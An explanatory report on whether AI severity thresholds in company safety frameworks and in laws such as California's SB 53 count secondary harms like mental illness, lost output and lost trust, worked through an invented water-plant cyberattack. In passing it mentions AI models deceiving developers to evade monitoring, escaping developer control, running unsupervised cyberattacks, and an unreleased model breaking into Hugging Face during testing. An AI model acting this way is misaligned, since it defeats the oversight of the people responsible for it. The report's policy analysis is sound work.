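# Do AI risk severity thresholds count secondary societal harms?

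## What is a severity threshold, and what is a secondary harm?

In AI governance, a severity threshold is the amount and kind of harm at which a safety framework or a law calls an outcome severe, catastrophic or reportable. It is usually a number of deaths or injuries, or a sum of money. Developers of the most capable AI models began to publish safety frameworks in 2023. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) reviewed the early ones in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and noted that sixteen companies had committed, at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to set out thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. In 2025, California put a threshold into law.

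Anyone who writes a severity threshold has to decide which harms count toward it. A serious cyberattack can kill or injure people and destroy property. It can also send frightened people to hospital, drive customers away from businesses that weren't attacked, and leave residents unwilling to believe the next official warning. It is often hard to tell from the text of a framework or law whether those later losses count.

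### Risk, and three things that people confuse

Regulators usually treat risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines it that way, and so do Koessler and colleagues. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. A 1% yearly chance of an accident that kills 200 people and a 10% yearly chance of one that kills 20 both come to two expected deaths a year. Many regulators also set separate limits for accidents that kill several people at once.

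A severity threshold such as "thousands of deaths" specifies how bad an outcome must be, but not how likely it may be. American aviation rules specify both: a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers have mostly not set a probability limit. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies seemed to ask whether a capability could possibly cause large-scale harm, with little attention to how likely the harm was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI at 0% on stating its risk tolerance as quantified severity times quantified probability. Without a probability limit, judgments about which risks are acceptable depend more on how severity is defined than they would in aviation.

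The probability of an event that has never happened is hard to estimate, so companies test the model instead. A capability threshold is the level of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards, and developers set it by reasoning back from severe outcomes. In the ideal procedure described by Koessler and colleagues, the developer first decides how much risk is too much, then maps the routes by which a model could lead to the harm, and then finds the level of ability at which those routes would push risk over the limit. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google uses a looser version, identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one, without attaching a number to "severe".

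A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the bar for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework's "High" capability threshold for biology instead depends on what a model can do. A model meets it by giving a person with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold before it has hurt anyone. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, based on evaluations of what the model could do.

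The terms can be confusing. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds", as Koessler and colleagues point out, although it defined them by what models can do.

An incident-reporting trigger, by contrast, is the kind of event after which a developer must notify an authority. California's SB 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. One type of incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about, so the severity threshold is part of the trigger. Other types require much less harm. A single bodily injury is enough if it results from loss of control of a model. No injury is needed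 if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act also has a low trigger, since one death can meet its definition of a "serious incident", which DLA Piper (2025) quotes.

Strictly speaking, a trigger written as an amount of harm is also a severity threshold, though a low one. Within the same statute, the harm that counts as "reportable" can be far smaller than the harm that counts as "catastrophic."

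### Direct and secondary harm

Direct harm is death, injury or destruction caused by the event itself. Secondary harm is caused by how people, markets and institutions react to an event or to reports of one. A false report can therefore cause secondary harm even if no event occurred.

Secondary harm comes in three kinds. A psychosocial casualty is a person who was not physically hurt but suffers lasting mental illness, or seeks emergency care because of fear or stress symptoms. An example is a parent who hears of a gas leak at a school and goes to the emergency department with a racing heart, having breathed no gas. Economic disruption is lost output, trade and services, as distinct from destroyed or stolen property. If one restaurant poisons its customers and the whole street loses trade for a month, the neighbours' lost trade is economic disruption. Damage to institutional trust is a loss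 of the public's willingness to believe and follow bodies such as health agencies, utilities, courts and election offices. Residents who receive one badly mistaken warning about their tap water may ignore the next one, even if it is correct.

Disaster researchers make a similar distinction for economic losses. *Economic loss*, an entry in the terminology of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines direct loss as the value of destroyed physical assets and indirect loss as the decline in economic value added that follows. Disaster Risk Gateway's *(Indirect economic) loss* gives examples of indirect losses ranging from a firm's interrupted business to a fall in GDP, and notes that they can occur outside the disaster area and often appear after a delay. Databases of disaster losses rarely include psychological harm, according to PreventionWeb's *Direct and indirect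 losses*.

The UN's term "indirect" overlaps with "secondary" as used here, but the terms don't mean exactly the same thing. When a laundry closes because its taps are dry, the event itself causes the lost output, but when a café closes because customers believe a rumour, the loss comes from people's reaction. These losses are hard to separate in any set of accounts, so it is simpler to count all lost output as economic disruption, while recognising that some of it would have occurred even if everyone had stayed calm.

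### An invented case: three days without treated water

Suppose a cyberattack stops a city's water treatment for three days while false reports of poisoning spread, and the losses are as follows.

| Loss | Amount | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 4 | Direct |
| Serious injuries | 20 | Direct |
| Property damage | $200 million | Direct |
| Unexposed people who seek care | 30,000 | Secondary: psychosocial |
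| People who develop a lasting mental disorder | 2,000 | Secondary: psychosocial |
| Lost output | $3 billion | Secondary: economic disruption |
| Trust in the water authority | Falls from 70% to 50% for two years | Secondary: institutional trust |

In variant A, an AI model carried out the intrusion without human supervision and also wrote the false reports. In variant B, the model wrote only the reports, and people did the rest.

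Some of the 2,000 may also be among the 30,000, so the number of psychosocial casualties is between 30,000 and 32,000. That is more than a thousand times the number of dead and seriously injured, but a night in a waiting room is not as bad as a death, so any scale that adds the two needs weights. Financial losses are easier to add. If the chance of such an attack is 1% a year (an invented figure, like the others), the expected property damage is $2 million a year. Including lost output raises the expected loss to $32 million a year, sixteen times as much, with the same probability of attack.

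A fall in trust is hard to price, and pricing it risks double counting. If residents who no longer believe the water authority stay away from the city's restaurants, the $3 billion already includes the restaurants' lost revenue. Any price put on the fall in trust has to exclude that revenue.

Variant B raises a further difficulty because the model was an amplifier, meaning it increased the harm from the attack without causing the attack. Its share of the damage is its marginal contribution, which is the harm that occurs with the model minus the harm that would have occurred without it. The water would still have stopped, people would still have spread rumours, and some of the 30,000 would still have gone to hospital because of them. The model added the rest of the harm, which nobody observes directly.

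Koessler and colleagues favour this kind of measure wherever AI worsens an existing danger. They want the increase measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also concede that the baseline is unsettled. It might be a world without AI, or a world that already contains every competitor's models. A developer who picks the second baseline can excuse much of its own model's risk on the grounds that competitors' models already pose it.

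### Two ways to leave a harm out

A definition can exclude secondary harm by not counting that kind of loss. SB 53 counts deaths, serious injuries, and damage to or loss of property. It does not list loss of trust, and whether it covers lost output is arguable because the statute includes intangible property. Other sources use broader lists. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) includes impacts on societal trust among its factors for severe or catastrophic harm. The expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a severity scale with separate columns for physical harm, property damage and financial loss, and the top level of the scale includes a worldwide breakdown of truth and trust.

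One respectable reason to keep the list of harms short is that some harms are hard to measure. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. Measures of deaths come close to meeting that standard, but measures of trust don't yet. Koessler and colleagues accept that regulators may want to start with what is easy to measure, such as fatalities, but add that nobody should neglect disinformation or societal disruption merely because the metrics don't exist.

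A rule about causation can shorten the list further without naming any kind of loss. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold might leave out second-order effects and count only harms that stem directly from the development, deployment or use of a system. In their example, harm by malicious users would be in scope, but harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI would not. They add that the lines can be blurry. In the water case, a resident might die in a car crash while fleeing a poisoning that never happened. A strict causation rule might exclude that death because it came through a rumour, even though deaths are easy to count. The EU's definition of a serious incident, by contrast, includes harm to which a system leads "directly or indirectly".

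A definition can also exclude secondary harm by leaving out the conduct that led to it. Qualifying conduct is the model behaviour that a definition requires before any resulting harm counts. Under SB 53, the losses must arise from an incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or one of a few serious crimes. Variant A meets this requirement because an unsupervised intrusion into a water plant is a cyberattack, so the remaining question is which losses count. Variant B does not meet it, even if the city had lost $300 billion, because writing false reports is not on the list.

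The two exclusions are independent, so a legislator could easily fix one without fixing the other. Adding lost output and mental illness to the list of losses would not make variant B count. Adding false reports to the list of conduct would make it count only if the reports caused enough losses that count, and such reports mostly cause secondary harm. Some frameworks, including Google's and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, do cover conduct close to variant B under the name harmful manipulation, meaning the risk that a model is used to distort beliefs or behaviour on a damaging scale.

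### What the count decides

The rest of a framework depends on these definitions. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if it can identify, among other things, a plausible way for that capability to produce severe harm. If it finds none, the capability gets no tracked threshold and none of the safeguards that come with one, though OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms below that level of severity. Google's framework treats a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels as posing an acceptable level of risk for further development and deployment, although Google's other policies still apply to it.

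SB 53 works the same way, with legal force. Large developers must set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, apply mitigations based on their assessments, and publish summaries of those assessments when they deploy a new model. All of these duties use the same definition of catastrophic risk. The statute does not require a developer to test whether its model can write very convincing false reports of poisoned water, because the definition does not cover false reports. If variant B then took place, the developer would, on a plain reading, not have to report it to the Office of Emergency Services either.

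## What do AI companies' safety frameworks count as severe harm?

SB 53 imposes one definition of catastrophic risk on large developers, but companies write their own definitions in their safety frameworks. OpenAI gives figures for casualties and financial losses, while Anthropic describes catastrophe in words. Google uses "severe" and "significant" throughout its framework without explaining how much harm either word means. None of the three companies mentions mental illness or lost public trust when explaining what makes a harm severe.

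### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe, in a footnote, if it causes thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

Lost output probably counts as "economic damage" in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI could have written "property damage" instead, and an attack is more likely to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by interrupting power, payments or trade than by destroying buildings and equipment. But the footnote doesn't explain the phrase, so someone could read it as covering only destroyed assets.

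Whether mental illness counts is less clear. "Grave injury" usually suggests a physical wound, but a psychiatrist could reasonably use the phrase for a lasting, disabling disorder, and OpenAI doesn't limit it to physical harm. A fall in public trust doesn't count unless it leads to deaths or financial losses.

The footnote also has no rule about how the harm must come about. OpenAI's wording does not distinguish a driver who dies fleeing a false alarm from someone killed by the attack itself. The footnote sets no time period and does not require the thousands to be harmed in a single event.

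OpenAI describes the harm behind particular capability thresholds more loosely than in the footnote. For a model that could help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen, it mentions millions of deaths and significant disruption to public life. For the "High" level in cybersecurity, it mentions an upset in the balance between attackers and defenders but gives no figure for deaths or dollars.

### The five criteria for tracking a capability

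The limits on secondary harm come mostly from a different part of the framework: the five criteria that a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks the capability behind it. OpenAI introduced them in April 2025 and drew in part on a framework by Meta, the owner of Facebook. In paraphrase, they are:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, to a severe harm.
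2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible scenario reaches the level of harm in the footnote.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator, using tools such as those of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harms immediately, or the harms are inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy them.

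Three capabilities currently qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research.

Secondary harm is hard to include in a threshold, partly because it is hard to measure. Testers can check whether a model finds flaws in software, and a model that finds more of them is more useful to an attacker. It is much less clear what test result would indicate how far a city's trust in its water authority might fall.

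OpenAI's "net new" criterion doesn't necessarily exclude rumours and panics, though both are far older than AI. Its wording allows for an old kind of outcome that becomes possible on a new scale, at a new price or for a new kind of perpetrator. If one person could spread thousands of convincing false reports across a city for a few dollars, that might well be net new.

The last criterion is the most restrictive. Some secondary harm is immediate, such as when frightened people reach emergency departments within hours or investors sell within minutes, but most of it is slower. Post-traumatic stress disorder can take months to appear, and patients can often get treatment for it. Businesses recover much of their trade, and a water authority can, at least in principle, win back trust. A company applying the criterion could therefore exclude most secondary harm on the grounds that it is not immediate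 and can be remedied.

OpenAI could also reach the opposite conclusion, because it doesn't say how complete a remedy has to be. A treatment that helps half the patients leaves the other half ill, and a remedy that no government would pay for may not count as "feasible."

This criterion screens capabilities, and it doesn't require OpenAI to ignore slow losses from a capability that already qualifies. Cybersecurity is on the list, so OpenAI can count months of lost trade from a cyberattack on a port along with the damage on the first day. The criterion matters most for a capability whose severe harm would be almost entirely slow and secondary. In 2025 OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet the criteria, but it didn't specify which ones persuasion failed.

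A long causal chain doesn't disqualify a capability, since OpenAI includes self-improvement as a category even though faster AI research doesn't hurt anyone by itself. OpenAI worries that new capabilities might arrive faster than its oversight can adapt, with severe consequences that are hard to predict, and it describes this risk as "potentially irremediable". Someone who thinks a collapse in public trust might become permanent could make a similar case in the same terms, but they would still have to show how it could lead to thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

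### Has OpenAI changed the criteria?

OpenAI announced its rewrite of the framework on August 18, 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the decision to models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that dates mostly from 2023. Constantin says OpenAI was pushed to act by the finding that Astra might meet the critical cybersecurity threshold and by another unreleased model's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. These events raise questions about what models can do and how closely OpenAI watches them, but have little to do with which losses count as severe. They therefore give no particular reason to expect a new definition of severe harm, although a full rewrite could change it.

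OpenAI was still using the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework on September 1, when it placed Astra at the Critical level and linked to the framework's April 2025 announcement. In that version, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the document before any of its models became that capable. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no new Preparedness Framework among its posts dated October 7 to November 9, 2026. The five criteria therefore appear to have been unchanged in early November, and it is unclear whether the rewritten framework will keep them.

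### Anthropic's words

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, explains in a footnote that "catastrophic risk" is a general term for the gravest harms that advanced AI might cause. Its examples are threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning and addresses legal definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance documents.

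Anthropic's definition is wider than OpenAI's in one respect, because it doesn't depend on any particular kind of loss. A worldwide banking panic or a breakdown of trust between governments could destabilize global systems without killing anyone directly, so secondary harm could be catastrophic in Anthropic's sense with no direct harm at all. But the definition is also much narrower, because the harm has to be global, or close to it. An attack that killed 5,000 people in one country would be severe by OpenAI's definition, but it isn't obvious that it would be catastrophic by Anthropic's.

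Anthropic is a little more concrete about particular capabilities. One of its thresholds concerns models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons capable of causing events with "consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". The consequences of COVID-19 included closed schools, lost work and considerable anger at health agencies, as well as deaths. If Anthropic means all of these, the threshold already counts secondary harm, but the policy's wording could also refer only to the death toll. The comparison applies only to this one threshold.

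Another Anthropic threshold concerns the automation of research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI. The harms Anthropic associates with it are threats to international security and rapid disruption of the global balance of power. These harms depend on how states respond to one another, and casualty counts would not measure them. Anthropic's evaluations under this threshold currently cover only AI research.

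Since February 2026 the policy has also required Risk Reports that quantify risk across all of Anthropic's deployed models (Anthropic, 2026). It is hard to quantify the risk of an outcome that has no stated size, so the figures in these reports depend on the scenario Anthropic chooses to analyse. The wording may also change soon, since Anthropic put five versions of the policy into effect between February and July 2026, one of which revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

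### Google's two levels

The current version of Google's framework, 3.1, dates from April 17, 2026. Previously, the framework had one main kind of capability threshold, the Critical Capability Level, for models that could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added the Tracked Capability Level, for "significant but not severe" harm. The glossary uses "significant" and "severe" to explain the two levels but doesn't define either word, so it is unclear where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

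A model reaches Google's critical level for cyberattacks when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". Regulators also calculate risk in terms of expected harm, but Google gives no numbers and does not list which losses count. Google could therefore comply with its framework whether it counted lost output and mental illness in full or left them out.

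Google's lower tier of thresholds, its Tracked Capability Levels, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and a model's ability to evade human control. Google has set none for cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, though it may add more. A cyberattack or deception campaign that causes significant harm therefore has no threshold at this tier, unlike a chemical attack that causes the same amount. Much of the damage from cyberattacks and manipulation is likely to come through disruption and fear, so lower-tier thresholds for them would be useful for covering secondary harm.

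Google also treats the speed of harm differently from OpenAI. It expects harm from manipulation to arrive more slowly than other harms, and it thinks society can defend itself to some extent. It takes both as reasons not to require costly security measures, but keeps the risk in its framework. OpenAI can treat slowness as a reason not to track a capability at all.

### The definitions side by side

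The table compares what each company's wording covers. "Not named" means that the company neither includes nor excludes the harm.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No number; existential or global | No number; "severe" or "significant" |
| Deaths | Yes | Yes, at that scale | Not named |
| Injuries | Yes, if "grave" | Not named | Not named |
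| Mental harm | Not named; "grave injury" might include it | Not named | Not named |
| Property | Yes, as economic damage | Not named | Not named |
| Lost output | Probably, as economic damage | Only if it destabilizes global systems | Not named |
| Trust | Not named | Only if its loss destabilizes global systems | Not named |
| Must causation be direct? | Not stated, but the harm from a tracked capability must be immediate or irremediable | Not stated | Not stated, but the harm must be additional |

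When a framework's wording leaves room for interpretation, people inside the company decide what counts as severe harm. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group approves the scenarios that link a capability to severe harm, and the company's leadership can reject the group's recommendations. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic notes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would like independent third parties to eventually judge developers' arguments.

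### Harm compared with what?

All three companies focus on the harm that AI adds, which affects how they treat secondary harm as much as their lists of losses do. They use different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

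Fixed baselines like these partly address the worry that a developer could excuse its own model by pointing to its competitors' models. But OpenAI and Google can still take competitors into account at a later stage. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it announces the change publicly, doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk and keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. When Google judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do, and reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models are available with few protections.

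The choice of baseline can determine whether a case like variant B of the water attack, in which the model only wrote the false reports, counts as severe harm. If the baseline is 2021, when someone would have had to write each report by hand, the model may have added many of the 30,000 hospital visits. If the baseline is a world in which several other models write equally good reports on request, it added almost none.

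### Harms that the companies handle elsewhere

OpenAI handles persuasion risks through several policies outside its Preparedness Framework. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), these include the Model Spec, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. OpenAI also supports technical standards and state laws that would help people trace the origin of AI-generated content, because it thinks many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

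The framework also leaves out emotional reliance, the dependence that some users develop on a chatbot for company or support. In the same passage as persuasion, OpenAI mentions continuing research on the "relational capabilities" of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being. Emotional reliance isn't secondary harm in the usual sense, because it comes from using the model and not from a reaction to an event. But like secondary harm, it is psychological, gradual and spread over many people, which makes it hard to fit into a severity threshold.

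If a chatbot had 500 million users and dependence on it gravely harmed one in 100,000, it would harm 5,000 people. That would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm if grave psychological harm counts, because the definition doesn't require a single event. Whether OpenAI's framework covered the harm would then depend on the five criteria. The harm would build up one user at a time, so it wouldn't be immediate, and OpenAI could argue that changes to the product would remedy it. A critic could reply that no change would help users who had already died.

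Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical threshold also brings requirements during development. OpenAI attaches no such threshold to persuasion or emotional well-being, so its control of those harms depends on how well its models and staff follow its other policies. OpenAI updated the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, organising it around values that include harm minimization and human agency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

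Anthropic addresses harms short of catastrophe through its Usage Policy, which restricts how customers use its models, and its research on societal impacts. It says it wants its Responsible Scaling Policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most. Google likewise addresses risks that aren't severe through its wider responsibility and safety practices.

### The water attack under each definition

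The hypothetical water attack isn't severe under OpenAI's definition. It kills or seriously injures 24 people, far short of the thousands in the definition. The financial loss is $3.2 billion even with lost output included, about a sixtieth of the $200 billion minimum implied by "hundreds of billions".

The 2,000 people who developed a lasting mental disorder could change that. If all of those disorders count as grave injuries, the total is 2,024 people, which just about amounts to thousands. If only half do, the total is 1,024 and the attack falls short again. So whether this attack meets OpenAI's definition depends on what "grave injury" means in the footnote and on how psychiatrists would grade the patients.

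Lost output matters less here, because many cities would have to suffer the same attack at once to reach OpenAI's threshold.

| Losses counted | Cities needed |
|---|---|
| Property damage only | 1,000 |
| Deaths and serious injuries only | 84 |
| Property damage and lost output | 63 |
| Deaths, serious injuries and all lasting mental disorders | 1 |

Counting lost output lowers the number of cities needed to reach the threshold only from 84 to 63, because casualties alone would reach it at a similar scale. The proportions are invented, and a different attack would give a different result. If an attack stopped payments across a continent for a month but hurt nobody, lost output would be almost the only harm that could make it count as severe.

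Under Anthropic's framework, the attack isn't catastrophic no matter how one counts the losses, because the collapse of one city's water supply doesn't destabilize global systems. Similar collapses in hundreds of cities across many countries might destabilize them.

Google's wording doesn't settle whether the attack is severe. Variant A, in which the model carried out the intrusion itself, falls under cyberattacks, where Google has no level for harm that is significant but not severe. If Google judged the attack to be only significant, the ability to cause it wouldn't be enough for a model to reach a threshold.

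Variant B shows how much the type of conduct matters. OpenAI tracks no capability that covers writing false reports, so unless it added a new category, even grave harm from them would be left to the Model Spec and OpenAI's misuse investigations. For Google, variant B resembles harmful manipulation, but the critical level refers to models that change beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model", and the residents in variant B read the reports without using the model. Read strictly, the threshold excludes them, although Google's general description of the risk is broad enough to include them, since it covers misuse of manipulative capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

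## What do laws on advanced AI count?

The invented water attack reaches OpenAI's definition of severe harm only if nearly all the lasting mental illness counts as grave injury. American state laws set much lower thresholds, so smaller disagreements about what counts as injury or property can decide whether an event is a catastrophe. California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and has applied since January 2026. New York and Illinois have enacted almost the same definition as California's, effective January 1, 2027. The EU has a broad definition for the risks that developers must assess and a separate one, with a very low threshold, for the incidents they must report.

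### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53 sets its threshold in its definition of "catastrophic risk". The enacted text, as reproduced by AGORA, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or releases it, will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or damage to and loss of property exceed $1 billion. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

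Either outcome has to arise from a single incident involving conduct the statute lists: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, escape from control, or an unsupervised cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

"Foreseeable and material" is the only guide to probability. Like the companies, California's legislators put no number on how likely a catastrophe must be.

SB 53's causal wording leaves fairly wide room for secondary harm. A model only has to contribute materially, so it can be one cause among several. The wording doesn't include "directly", and "arising from" is a loose connection in ordinary English. If a model attacks a water plant on its own and a resident dies in a car crash while fleeing, that death can plausibly count toward the law's 50-person threshold. So SB 53 doesn't have the strict causation rule that Koessler and colleagues describe as an option.

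The requirement of a single incident is more restrictive. If a model defrauded 1,000 companies of $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 1,000 incidents, each far below the threshold. Secondary harm also often builds up across many places and over months, and for it to count, someone would have to trace it all back to one event.

SB 53 also exempts risks from information that anyone could find, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as the one behind a chatbot). The exemption most obviously covers textbook chemistry, but it could also protect a developer whose model merely repeats a rumour already circulating.

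### Is mental illness a "serious injury"?

SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury". The water attack killed or seriously injured 24 people, so 27 more would take the total past 50. If 27 of the 2,000 residents with lasting mental disorders (1.35%) count as seriously injured, the attack in variant A is catastrophic under the California law.

The best argument for counting mental illness as a "serious injury" comes from the wording elsewhere in SB 53. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) if it results in death or "bodily injury". It must warn an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or "serious physical injury". Courts often presume that a legislature uses different words to mean different things. On that presumption, "serious injury" covers more than bodily or physical injury and could include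 a disabling mental illness. SB 53 also requires that it be construed liberally to carry out its purposes.

On the other hand, the phrase comes immediately after "death", and most of the conduct on the list brings wounds and sickness to mind. An analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), written for a hearing on September 11, also gives a little evidence of how people in the legislature understood the threshold. It summarises the threshold as "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", and staff who left out injuries altogether were probably not thinking about post-traumatic stress. But the summary is loose and should carry little weight against the wording of the statute.

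A court could reasonably decide either way, but the wording seems to slightly favour counting a severe, diagnosed disorder if the incident caused it. It gives much less support to counting the 30,000 people who sought care without having been exposed to anything. That many patients at once can overwhelm a city's hospitals, but it is hard to call each frightening night in an emergency department a serious injury.

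Anyone who wants to exclude mental illness entirely would have to explain why the legislature wrote "physical" in one place and not in the other. But if mental illness counts, a threshold of 51 people is very low. Almost any frightening attack on a large city would pass it if a few dozen residents developed a serious mental illness.

### Is lost output "property"?

The statute defines property as "tangible or intangible property", so property isn't limited to physical objects, but the definition clarifies little else. Intangible property ordinarily includes money in a bank account, patents, contract rights, and a business's goodwill, meaning the expectation that its customers will come back.

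Some economic disruption therefore counts as loss of property. If an attack wipes out payment records and nobody can establish who is owed what, people have lost intangible property. If false rumours permanently ruin a restaurant's reputation, its owner could argue that the restaurant has lost its goodwill. Three days of lost sales are harder to count, because the restaurant never owned its customers' future spending. Similarly, a factory that stands idle for a week may lose a great deal of money without losing any property.

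SB 53 excludes any fall in the value of equity, meaning shares in a company, from the property losses that count. Both sides could use this exclusion in arguing over whether other purely financial losses count. Legislators apparently thought that someone might otherwise count such a fall as damage to property, which suggests that "property" is wide enough to include purely financial losses. Since they excluded only one such loss, others could still count. But shares fall when investors expect lower profits, or when they panic. It would be strange to exclude the fall in a company's value and then count the lost profits that caused it.

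A practical reason for SB 53 to exclude share price losses is that prices can move by billions of dollars in a day for reasons unrelated to the incident. The exclusion also avoids some double counting, since a company's lost sales and the resulting fall in its share price are largely the same loss. But it removes one of the few secondary harms that anyone can measure quickly. If investors sell because of a false report, a company can lose $1 billion in value within minutes, and SB 53 does not count that loss.

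The water attack causes $200 million in property damage and $3 billion in lost output. It passes the financial threshold if more than $800 million of the lost output, a little over a quarter, counts as lost property. Spoiled stock, broken contracts and lost goodwill could conceivably add up to that much, but unsold meals and idle staff would probably make up most of the $3 billion.

Lost trust in the water authority doesn't count on any reading, unless it leads to casualties or lost property. SB 53 does mention trust, but in the legislature's findings, which state that publishing more information about frontier AI would benefit public trust in the technology.

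### How the bill changed

The enacted definition is narrower than an earlier one in several ways that affect secondary harm. The table compares the final text with the bill as it stood on July 8, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described in its analysis for a July 16 hearing.

| | July 2025 version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries | More than 100 people | More than 50 people |
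| Financial harm | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, excluding lost equity value |
| Occasion | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
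| Reportable theft of model weights | Any | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Reportable loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | If it causes death or bodily injury |

According to the committee's September analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The changes it lists include exempting public information, excluding lost equity value, and counting certain incidents only if they result in harm. However, legislators also broadened the bill by halving the number of casualties needed to meet its threshold.

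The July wording, "damage to rights in money or property", was better suited to counting economic disruption. If a cyberattack leaves a customer unable to pay a supplier, it has damaged the supplier's right to the money. But a café whose customers stay away because of a rumour had no right to their money, so its lost trade might have been left out in July as well. The broader phrase would probably have covered unpaid debts and broken contracts, but perhaps not much other economic disruption.

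The change to "cyberattack" probably excludes more secondary harm than the change to "property". Under the July version, an attack on a water system could count if human hackers ran it and the model only assisted them. Under the enacted version, that attack doesn't count, so neither its direct harm nor its secondary harm counts.

Removing "scheme, or course of conduct" had a similar effect. A model that committed fraud every day for a year could have met the July definition through its total losses. The removed wording would also have suited slow harms better, though only those that followed from a listed crime or attack.

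Neither version included false reports as such, so variant B would have failed in July too. Something close to it could pass the enacted test in two ways, provided the losses reached the threshold. If the model wrote the reports on its own initiative to sell fake water filters, it would be taking money by deception, which is theft by false pretense. If it wrote them after escaping its developer's control, the escape would be the qualifying conduct. But if a person asks a model for false reports and then spreads them, neither applies, however many people are hurt.

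### New York and Illinois

New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, began with a different definition. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 set a threshold of more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). This summary doesn't limit damages to property, so the bill might have made it easier to count lost output, though its full text may define the word more narrowly. The bill also had a stricter rule on causation. Harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, which could have excluded many harms that come through other people's reactions.

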